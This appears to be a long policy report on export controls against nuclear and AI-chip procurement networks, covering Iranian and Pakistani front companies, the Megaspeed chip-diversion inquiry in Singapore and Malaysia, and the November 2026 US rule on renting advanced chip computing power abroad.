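Hu's scheme began three years after the Security Council had told every country to adopt export controls, and it ran through two countries that had them. The order had less effect elsewhere. In 2019, Albright and colleagues scored 200 countries and territories and found that about 120 had no export controls in any general sense. Only 29 earned at least two-thirds of the points. The scoring method is their own, but a gap that large does not depend on its details.

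When governments did act, the trade tended to move elsewhere. *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes an American indictment of sixteen people and companies accused of buying electronics for Iran. The goods had military uses, including in roadside bombs, but were not for the nuclear programme. None of the defendants had stood trial when the study appeared, so the details here are allegations. From 2004 most of the orders came from four companies in Dubai that shared one address and the same two managers. The United States learned of the main company, Mayrow General Trading, in March 2005 and pressed the Emirates to stop it. The Emirates closed it in March 2007. By then a company in Malaysia, which still had no strategic trade law, was already placing orders, and it took over after the closure.

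The Malaysian company allegedly told a New Jersey supplier that some tilt sensors were for the electrical engineering department of a Malaysian university. Its Iranian customer had suggested the university by e-mail, adding that the trader could "use any other company as end-user that you think is better". Six months later, a British company ordered the same model from the supplier on behalf of the University of Manchester. Universities buy such instruments, so the supplier would have had no reason to find either order odd. But a seller can easily find a university department and e-mail it to check an order, and the department has nothing to lose by answering.

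Some sellers did refuse orders. In another American case, an Irish trading firm allegedly sought F-5 fighter parts for Iran in 2005. According to Albright and colleagues, the American supplier repeatedly turned the order down because the firm would not say enough about the end user, and at least one freight company refused to ship without a licence. The firm then found another freight company willing to pose as the recipient. The trading firm's suppliers thought it was a global business, and a Rolls-Royce official who visited was reportedly speechless to find a father and son working from a small house in the west of Ireland. The two men deny the charges.

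Pakistan's buyers responded to enforcement more quickly, by registering a new company. The main American tool against them is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* used trade data and company registers up to 2023 to trace one network's suppliers in the Emirates.

| Supplier in the Emirates | Set up | Put on the Entity List | Shipments to the network's companies in Pakistan |
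|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Trading by 2014 | March 2020 | Went on until July 2021 |
| Odyssey | May 2020 | February 2022 | More than 80 to one company from April 2021 |
| Taantu | March 2022 | Not by June 2023 | More than 40 to the same company in the second half of 2022 |

Each replacement was in business within about two months of the listing it evaded. The Commerce Department said Pegasus had given it false information during an end-use check. The Wisconsin Project thinks the network probably created Odyssey and Taantu for this trade. It also names A.Q. Khan's old laboratory as one of the Pakistani side's customers, but says only that some of the goods may have gone there.

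The companies' names had changed much more than the people behind them. A shareholder of Odyssey was the registered manager of Pegasus, the same man was an executive of both main Pakistani buyers, and the two buyers had offices in one building in Islamabad. The websites of Odyssey, Taantu and both buyers shared one internet address in Pakistan. A seller who checked only whether Taantu was on the list would have found no match. The Wisconsin Project recommends listing the individuals as well, which seems the obvious remedy, although a determined buyer can have someone who isn't listed sign the forms.

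Other purchases did not need a foreign hub. A man in Connecticut admitted sending a radiation-measuring instrument to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission without a licence between August 2012 and January 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Executive gets prison sentence for illegal exports* describes an American executive who received a year in prison for supplying computer equipment to the same commission from 2006 to 2015.

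In August 2025 Iran International's *Iran runs covert nuclear procurement network with Vienna-based front firms* (2025) reported that companies in Austria were buying for an Iranian defence body that the United States regards as the successor to Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Iran International is a Persian-language broadcaster in London that is hostile to the Iranian government. Company records support part of its story. Better Way, registered in 2018 as an online retailer, shares a residential address in Vienna with two other firms that have Iranian managers. An Iranian company linked to two of the defence body's staff names Better Way as a European partner. The claim that the network bought nuclear-related equipment comes from one unnamed source. Better Way's manager denies any connection with the nuclear programme and says that many Iranian firms list foreign addresses to look bigger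 than they are. That may be true, but if Better Way did order laboratory equipment, the seller had reason to ask why an online retailer with no website wanted it.

So the laws did not end this kind of buying. It is harder to say how much they reduced it, because only discovered cases are on record and nobody counts the orders that traders decided not to place. The burden of complying with the laws is also hard to see. Hu's small customers in China seem to have been willing to break the law just to avoid the paperwork.

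### What supply controls achieve

Most defenders of export controls claim only modest benefits for them. Albright and colleagues accept that no single tool can stop a determined country such as Iran or North Korea, but argue that controls, especially combined with sanctions, slow and complicate a programme and help governments detect it earlier, which leaves more time for diplomacy. Spector (2016), in *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods*, adds that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group appear to have stopped leaks of equipment made specially for nuclear use, forcing Iran and North Korea to rely on dual-use goods and what they could make themselves. If so, this is a considerable change from the 1990s, when Khan's network could offer a whole plant.

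Sceptics reply that a state with competent engineers does not need the network or the suppliers. In International Security in 2014, the physicist R. Scott Kemp used the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries to argue that even developing states can now build simple centrifuges largely on their own, so controls on technology cannot be the main barrier to a bomb.

Iran's record gives the sceptics some support. Natanz had no working centrifuges in 2002 and 10,000 in 2015, with 9,000 more ready to run, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Act now to deter the next nuclear smuggling state*. For most of that time the country was under American sanctions, and from 2008 a Security Council resolution banned dual-use nuclear exports to it. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* describes its growing mastery of centrifuge design and manufacture. (The IR-1 is Iran's version of the P-1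 that Khan's network sold it.)

But Iran did not do this alone. It started with the network's drawings and parts, and was still smuggling in gauges twenty years after the first meeting in Dubai. *Next steps to stop an illicit trade* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2018) states that all recent nuclear weapons programmes have relied heavily on illicit purchases, including those of Iraq, Iran and, at least for enrichment, North Korea. This is good evidence that governments prefer to buy, but weaker evidence that they have to. A country that can get an excellent gauge from Shanghai has no reason to spend years learning to make a mediocre one, even if it could. But if making the gauge takes years, a refusal delays the buyer by those years, which is all that the modest defence of controls requires.

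The two sides are partly talking about different countries. Libya's engineers never finished connecting a single group of centrifuges, and refusing to supply parts could have ended a programme like theirs. Iran had more engineers and industry, and Pakistan had earlier kept Kahuta running despite refusals. Kemp's point about simple centrifuges does not settle how long a plant takes, because making thousands that run for years is a much larger task than building a few in a laboratory.

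Estimates of how many years export controls gained deserve caution. Fifteen years passed between the network's offer to Iran in 1987 and the exposure of Natanz in 2002, but export controls explain little of that delay, because the containers shipped in the 1990s met none and Iran's complaint was about poor parts. After 2002, diplomacy and sabotage also slowed the work, and we cannot observe how fast Iran would have moved without export controls.

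There is better evidence that controls expose programmes. A buyer who has to work through middlemen leaves messages, invoices and people who may talk, while a state that made everything at home would not. When the police arrested Cheng, the FBI recovered tens of thousands of e-mails and chats from his computer. His exchanges with Jamili alone ran to more than 60,000 lines, and the material also included information about two other networks.

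Controls could weaken this advantage if they push states to make more themselves. In April 2019 Iran's president opened a vacuum technology centre near the enrichment plant at Fordow, and Iran said it could now make pressure gauges there, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2020), an American institute that favours strong sanctions. The foundation was not sure the claim was true. Albright and colleagues note that states often buy a controlled product in order to copy it and then import less sensitive components for the copy. Some of the trail would then survive, but as orders for more ordinary goods, which a licensing officer is less likely to see. 3-D printing and other newer manufacturing methods may make copying easier, though Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that new technologies do not by themselves help or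 hinder proliferation.

Spector complains that governments punish the middlemen but not the customer. Courts convicted Hu and Cheng, but he found that the supplier states had stayed silent about the gauges still in use at Natanz. No international body had declared it an offence for a state to run a smuggling operation that violates other countries' export laws. He wants the Security Council and other bodies to make that declaration, and the supplier states to demand their goods back. He admits that recovering the goods will always be difficult, but points to several successful demands since the mid-1980s. He thinks even a failed demand would make it harder for the offending state to present its programme as legitimate.

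The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a similar approach to new purchases. Iran had to buy nuclear-related goods through an official channel, and its government, rather than a trading company, had to sign the end-user statement, so a false name would have put the state itself in breach of the agreement. The channel received only 37 requests between 2016 and June 2018, according to the Washington Institute, while a UN report that month described several shipments of dual-use goods that had bypassed it. The institute took the low number as a sign that secret buying had continued. Exporters' reluctance to deal with Iran at all may also explain part of it, especially after the United States left the agreement in May 2018.

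## Megaspeed and the suspected diversion of AI chips through Singapore and Malaysia

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. These chips are used to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The rules identify controlled chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The chips are dual-use items, since a data centre can run a shopping assistant one month and military software the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, says in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that computing power on this scale could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

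Until November 2026, whether a sale needed a licence depended mainly on where the chips were going and who owned the buyer. Shipping them to China required one. From November 2023, so did selling them to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips stayed in Singapore or Malaysia, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Singapore company with no Chinese parent could usually buy chips without a licence and rent their computing power to customers in China.

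Those rules determine what investigators would have to show about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. If someone moved its chips to China without a licence, that was diversion. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, its purchases needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If neither was true and it only rented computing power to Chinese customers, it probably broke no American rule at the time.

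### The company and its owners

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), a Straits Times article, traces the company's history to September 2015, when it began as 7Road International. Bloomberg has described it as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is also the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director from that month until November. A new Singapore company, Swiftdata, then took over all the shares.

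Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, which made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Such fast growth gave sellers a reason to ask who was paying. There might have been a legitimate explanation, because cloud companies often buy hardware with money from lenders or from customers who have promised to rent it.

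Swiftdata became Megaspeed's owner in November 2023, the same month Washington began requiring licences for AI chip sales to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world. No published document connects the two events, but under the new rule a seller first needed to establish who owned Swiftdata. The company register names a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, as sole director of both companies, but a director is not necessarily the beneficial owner. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a building where reporters later found an interior design firm. Small companies often register at another firm's address, so this alone proves little, though the parent of a company that had bought billions of dollars of equipment might be expected to have an office.

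The list of directors also did not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. Huang ceased to be a director in November 2023, but American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left on 30 August that year. Singapore's government later described her as one of the company's key controllers.

### The American inquiry

Commerce Department officials opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales for possible diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. These dates come from the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of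 Commerce and Department of Justice* (17 November 2026).

Neither department has published what the agents found or said which premises they visited. The location matters because Megaspeed's chips were in data centres outside Singapore. Agents could read invoices and question managers at a Singapore office, but they could count the chips only at the data centres.

Nvidia keeps its own "no sell" list, but other companies build its chips into servers and sell the finished machines. A server maker or reseller that relied on public lists would have had no warning about Megaspeed for another seventeen months. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, five months after Nvidia's decision, but it is a single figure for the whole period, so it does not show whether deliveries continued after the decision.

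Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), an article on a news site that follows the case, found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November 2026.

### A listing based on risk

On 23 November the Commerce Department filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Officials will normally refuse a licence to supply any of them.

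| Company | Country in the rule | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The cloud company, formerly 7Road International |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba; had a financing arrangement with Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary and data-centre tenant |
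| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary, although "PT" normally marks an Indonesian company |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

The rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, lists the companies because of a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion to unauthorised users. It does not identify any diverted chips, route or recipient. The regulations also let officials list a company when they have reasonable cause to believe it has already taken part in such conduct, but they did not use that ground here. They may lack the evidence, or they may be keeping it for a criminal case. An interdepartmental committee makes these decisions without a hearing, so a listing reflects officials' concerns but does not establish what a company did.

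Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. On 12 November it announced that an American law firm would take a full inventory of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. An inventory is the right test because Nvidia's sales records could be compared with the chips in the racks. The result would be more credible if investigators made the comparison or could repeat it, since Megaspeed is paying the law firm.

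Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to use all legal avenues against it, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). The company also said that Apex had never diverted any restricted chips, but the rule does not allege that it did. To answer the rule, Alibaba would have to explain the financing arrangement with Speedmatrix, which allegedly paid for Nvidia servers.

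The listing's reach is also disputed. Pereira's *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the rule lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission could have been serious, because factories in Asia make Nvidia's chips and many of the servers that hold them. A Commerce spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Another official said existing rules already gave the department authority over such chips.

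The timing is harder to defend. Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and could have listed it when Nvidia stopped selling to it. It acted only after press coverage had made the company a political issue in Washington and a Republican senator, Pete Ricketts, had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. Secrecy can explain little of the delay after June 2025, because agents had interviewed the chief executive by then and Megaspeed knew about the inquiry. Before that, investigators may have had good reason to leave it unlisted while they collected evidence.

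### What Singapore and Malaysia say

Singapore's police and customs opened an inquiry into several companies and their officers in February 2025. They suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry stressed that no foreign government had asked for the inquiry and that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Breaking an American licensing rule is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but deceiving a supplier about a purchase can be.

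Police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed such offences. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government barred her from returning to Singapore. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the Singapore authorities attributed the finding of insufficient evidence partly to a lack of information from the United States. They asked about Supermicro, an American server maker, in 2025 and say they have received limited help. To prove a false declaration, police need to know what the buyer told the seller, and many of the sellers in this trade are American. A finding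 of insufficient evidence is weaker when police lack those records. Washington emphasises the joint check of June 2025. Both accounts may be accurate, because prosecutors building a criminal case often accept more help than they give.

Malaysia seems to have been the least informed, though many of the chips were supposed to be there. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry said this did not mean it had cleared anyone, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). It was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether lawfully. The same day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country, and that neither Singapore nor the United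 States had made a formal request.

If Anwar is right, the American inquiry ran for about two years without a formal request to Malaysia, the country best able to inspect the data centres and compare import and export records. Malaysian officials had visited sites where Speedmatrix rents space, but the ministry described these visits as routine monitoring, and nobody has published a count of what the officials saw.

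### Seizures and prosecutions

The evidence that other traders have sent AI chips through the region illegally is more concrete. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. On 5 June 2026 customs officers inspecting cargo in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The shipping documents described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October officers there found 30 more servers, declared as electric components.

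Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that customs officials believe one syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including both consignments. They have called in a Malaysian firm that helped with the October shipment, but have not disclosed the destination. No court has ruled on either case.

The customs department valued the servers seized in October at about $400,000 each. Neither report gives the declared value. If it was close to the real value, an officer who knew nothing about AI could have noticed that the price was too high for "electric components." The shipper could have understated the value too, but would then have had trouble insuring the cargo.

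The two seizures together were worth about $25 million, which is small compared with the cases in American courts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the indictment of several Supermicro employees accused of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion to a company that allegedly passed the servers on to China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending chips worth tens of millions of dollars from a company in California through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. The Justice Department says it has charged seventeen people in six separate chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

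Singapore has prosecuted similar conduct as deception. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud by false representation, and it later charged a fourth executive in its inquiry into Nvidia chips. Prosecutors can bring a fraud case without Singapore adopting American export policy, but they need a supplier who will testify that the buyer lied, and that testimony is weaker if the supplier suspected the truth.

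### Reading the trade figures

Seizures and indictments cover only the shipments officials found. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025. Comparing two countries' customs records is one way to test such estimates. A server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear as both a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. If China records far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia records leaving for China, the gap needs an explanation.

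Such a gap could mean that the missing goods left Malaysia under another description or with another stated destination. The false descriptions on the servers seized at the airport would produce this kind of gap. Importers have less reason to hide a server from Chinese customs than from Malaysian customs, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. If the servers were worth as much as those seized in October, each $1 billion of unexplained difference would represent about 2,500 machines.

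But a gap can have lawful causes. Customs services generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination the exporter knows. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia, so the two totals disagree even though nobody has hidden anything.

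Malaysia makes enough servers for this effect to be large. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in the southern state of Johor, next to Singapore, in 2023. Supermicro's new capacity there started shipping at the end of 2024, with a monthly output of up to 5,000 racks. Assuming a low price of $100,000 per rack, a year at that rate would be worth $6 billion. If distributors in Singapore or Hong Kong sent a tenth of that on to China, the two countries' records could differ by $600 million without any false declarations.

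Customs codes for servers also cover machines that anyone may sell to China because they contain no controlled chip. Officials in one country may classify goods as servers while officials in the other classify them as parts. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but that typically adds only a few per cent and could not explain a large gap.

The average price per machine in China's records would be more informative. An ordinary server costs thousands of dollars, while one full of advanced AI chips costs hundreds of thousands, so a high average would strengthen the suspicion considerably. Researchers could also check whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong could account for the missing servers, and whether any gap narrowed after Malaysia introduced its permits in July 2025. Without such checks, a gap is a good reason to investigate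 but a poor estimate of how much was smuggled.

Import surges have the same weakness. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays Taiwanese trade data that it got through a news site and a post on X. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The figures raised fears that chips were being rerouted to China. But Malaysia was building data centres very quickly, and buyers had a reason to order early because an American rule that would have limited the country's purchases was due to take effect that May. The US government withdrew the rule before enforcing it.

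The public suspicion about Megaspeed rests on Bloomberg reporting, summarised by Epoch AI, which implies that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. This comparison is better evidence than national trade figures because it concerns one buyer and one kind of product. The chips missing from the Malaysian count could still be in storage, with a lawful customer or in a data centre in another country, such as Thailand, where Megaspeed had a subsidiary. Each of these explanations would leave records that Megaspeed could produce, such as a warehouse bill or a shipping document.

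### What Malaysia and Nvidia asked about the users

Even a complete count of the chips would not show who was using them. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia did not require a licence to import AI chips or require data centres to disclose their end users. Its permit rule applied only when a chip left the country. A Chinese company could use a server in Johor for years without any Malaysian official having a legal reason to know. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

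Nvidia asked for more than the Malaysian government did. It requires its cloud partners to supply some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Megaspeed describes itself as such a partner, so Nvidia should have had at least some information about who was renting its chips. These terms show that Nvidia treated renting to Chinese customers as normal business, which was legal at the time.

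A percentage cap is reliable only if the partner describes its customers accurately. A Chinese group that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese only if the partner checks who owns the subsidiary, and a partner close to its limit has a reason not to check. Nvidia could compare a partner's customer list with its own sales contacts, but it would also lose revenue if it found a breach. Teoh's report does not describe how Nvidia checked the information or what happened to partners that exceeded the cap.

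The data centre's landlord knows less. Speedmatrix rented space in buildings that other companies ran, and a landlord sees the racks, the electricity bill and the tenant's name but doesn't need to know whose programs are running. Suspicion of a tenant still hurts landlords and lenders. Shares in YTL Power, whose data-centre business is also an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of their value in the week the Megaspeed story broke, as investors tried to determine how much of its capacity Megaspeed was renting. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. Until November 2026 neither government had required a data centre to identify the customers behind such a tenant, though the American rule on remote access, published four days before the listing, began to change that.

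## Renting computing power from abroad: the US rule of November 2026

A company in Shenzhen that wants to use chips in Malaysia opens an account with a data-centre operator there, or with a reseller, and agrees a price for a set number of chips and weeks. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload their data and programs, and run them on the rented machines. They then download the result, which may be a trained AI model that fits on an ordinary hard disk. This is more like a power company sending uranium to Urenco for enrichment than like Libya buying centrifuges, because the customer gets the product without owning any equipment. The chips stay in the data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

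### Why renting was not an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the rules also covered selling computing capacity, and explained that a provider could not see what its customers were running. BIS (2009) replied in January that they did not cover it, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

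A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign user exported data produced on the rented machines, the provider would not normally count as the exporter. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) pointed out that the early opinions put the burden of compliance on the user. An American provider did need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But because providers did not have to ask who their customers were, they were unlikely to find out.

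BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. Even foreign government users needed no licence for certain restricted encryption software, as long as it stayed on the American server.

The 2009 answer suited the services the company had described, storing data and running set programs. It became much harder to defend after October 2022, when Washington stopped Chinese companies from importing advanced AI chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. In May 2025 BIS warned that a provider might need a licence to train AI models for Chinese companies if the parties knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *AI diffusion rule rescinded* that earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American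 cloud providers, while this guidance also covered foreign ones. Like the catch-all controls that followed the Khan affair, the warning applied only if somebody knew about the weapons use, so a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model was still a lawful customer.

### What the rule covers

The November rule applies to the chips and does not declare that renting out their computing power is an export. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. The group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China (which for this purpose includes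 Hong Kong), Iran, Libya and North Korea, but not Pakistan.

BIS decides applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It also appears to leave out data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. If so, a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia would still fall under the 2009 opinion. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows the old position considerably without overturning it.

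The number of chips it takes to cross the threshold depends on the TPP of each model. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100.

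| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

Servers usually hold eight H100s, so 758 chips would fill 95 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, those servers would draw just under one megawatt before cooling. In its 2025 guidance, BIS suggested extra scrutiny for data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, so the new threshold covers much smaller operations. Nvidia also sells chips of the B200 generation in racks of 72, and five of those racks would reach the threshold.

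TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how much hardware customers can use at once, not how long they use it. Whose use counts is less clear, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in one building, they exceed the threshold only as a group, and a cautious provider would count them together.

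The count also covers linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 400 more in Thailand would exceed the limit if the two sites worked as one system. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. This could help operators keep accurate records, but officials would need to check that the separation was real.

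### Changes of use and the 90 days

A seller of chips may not know who will rent them two years later, so the rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre served only Malaysian banks when it bought its chips and then starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, the operator, or whoever makes the change, needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. This is the largest departure from the export controls of the Khan period, when the exporting state's authority usually ended once the goods had arrived. Officials still have to find out about the change, though, and nothing crosses a border when it happens.

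Making a product abroad does not remove the requirement either. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product can be exempt from American control if American parts make up only a small share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, companies that know of the prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption here, so the requirement still applies to controlled American chips built into a foreign-made server.

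Providers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threatens their future supply of chips, which is what Washington can most easily control. It would worry a growing cloud company much more than one that already has all the chips it needs.

### A licence for five more countries

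The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. BIS says the five present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The United Arab Emirates, Khan's hub, is not among them because an older licence requirement already covers it. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

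For most other sales in these countries, a licensing official will now see an application before the chips ship, which usually did not happen when Megaspeed was buying. An application still consists largely of what the buyer tells the seller, as it did for the gauges that MKS sold in Shanghai. But officials can now compare several applications from one group of companies and refuse orders they doubt.

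BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists possible responses, including import restrictions, more licence requirements and Entity List designations for the foreign companies involved. The threat gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to help even though neither has agreed to the rule.

### What counts as knowledge

The rule's reach depends almost entirely on what counts as "knowledge". BIS's regulations define it to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. According to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the same test has applied since 1988 in American law on foreign bribery, where the usual problem is a payment through an agent. A company that pays an agent an enormous commission and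 deliberately avoids asking why can be liable if the agent pays a bribe.

In 2004, a few months after Khan's confession, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made sellers responsible for what a reasonable person in their position would have understood. The older wording was still in force in August 2026, so an honest but careless provider has a better defence than it would have had under the proposal. The difference would matter to people like the managers at SCOPE, who accepted most of their first year's business without a written statement of use.

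BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns companies not to "self-blind" and lists red flags. One is a customer that refuses to disclose where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters the seller cannot determine. Others are a business first supplied with advanced chips after October 2022, an end user whose address is a law office or virtual office, and a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users have their headquarters outside China. A red flag is not proof, but a provider that sees several and carries on will find it hard to claim that it did not know.

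### How to establish an ultimate parent

Chip sellers have had to ask about a buyer's parent company since November 2023, when the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad began. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May. A legal briefing on Mondaq advised companies that had read the pause in enforcement as a general relaxation to review their recent sales. The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

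In this invented example, a Singapore company called Alder asks in December 2026 to rent 800 H100s for a year from a Malaysian data-centre operator. At 15,832 TPP each, the chips total 12,665,600 TPP, which is over the threshold. Alder has a Singaporean director, a small office and a bank account in its own name. The company register shows that its only shareholder is Birch, a holding company in Dubai. Birch's ownership is not public, but its sole owner is Cedar, a technology group with its headquarters in Shenzhen.

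If the operator checks only Alder's address, it sees a Singapore customer. One search of the register leads to Birch, and a careless checker might stop there and record a parent in the Emirates. To find Cedar, the operator has to ask Alder for Birch's register of shareholders and the name of whoever controls Birch. Alder will probably respond in one of three ways. It may produce the papers, and the operator must then apply for a licence. It may refuse, which is a red flag, and an operator that signs the contract anyway is avoiding the answer. Or it may supply a false register naming a Dubai businessman as the owner.

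In the third case the operator has much the same problem as an exporter holding an end-user certificate, because the person under scrutiny supplied the evidence. The operator can check the claim against other facts, such as who is paying, whose engineers log in, and whether a businessman with no history in computing has a use for 800 AI chips. If all of these fit the false story, Cedar gets the chips it wanted, and the operator probably lacks knowledge and may have broken no rule.

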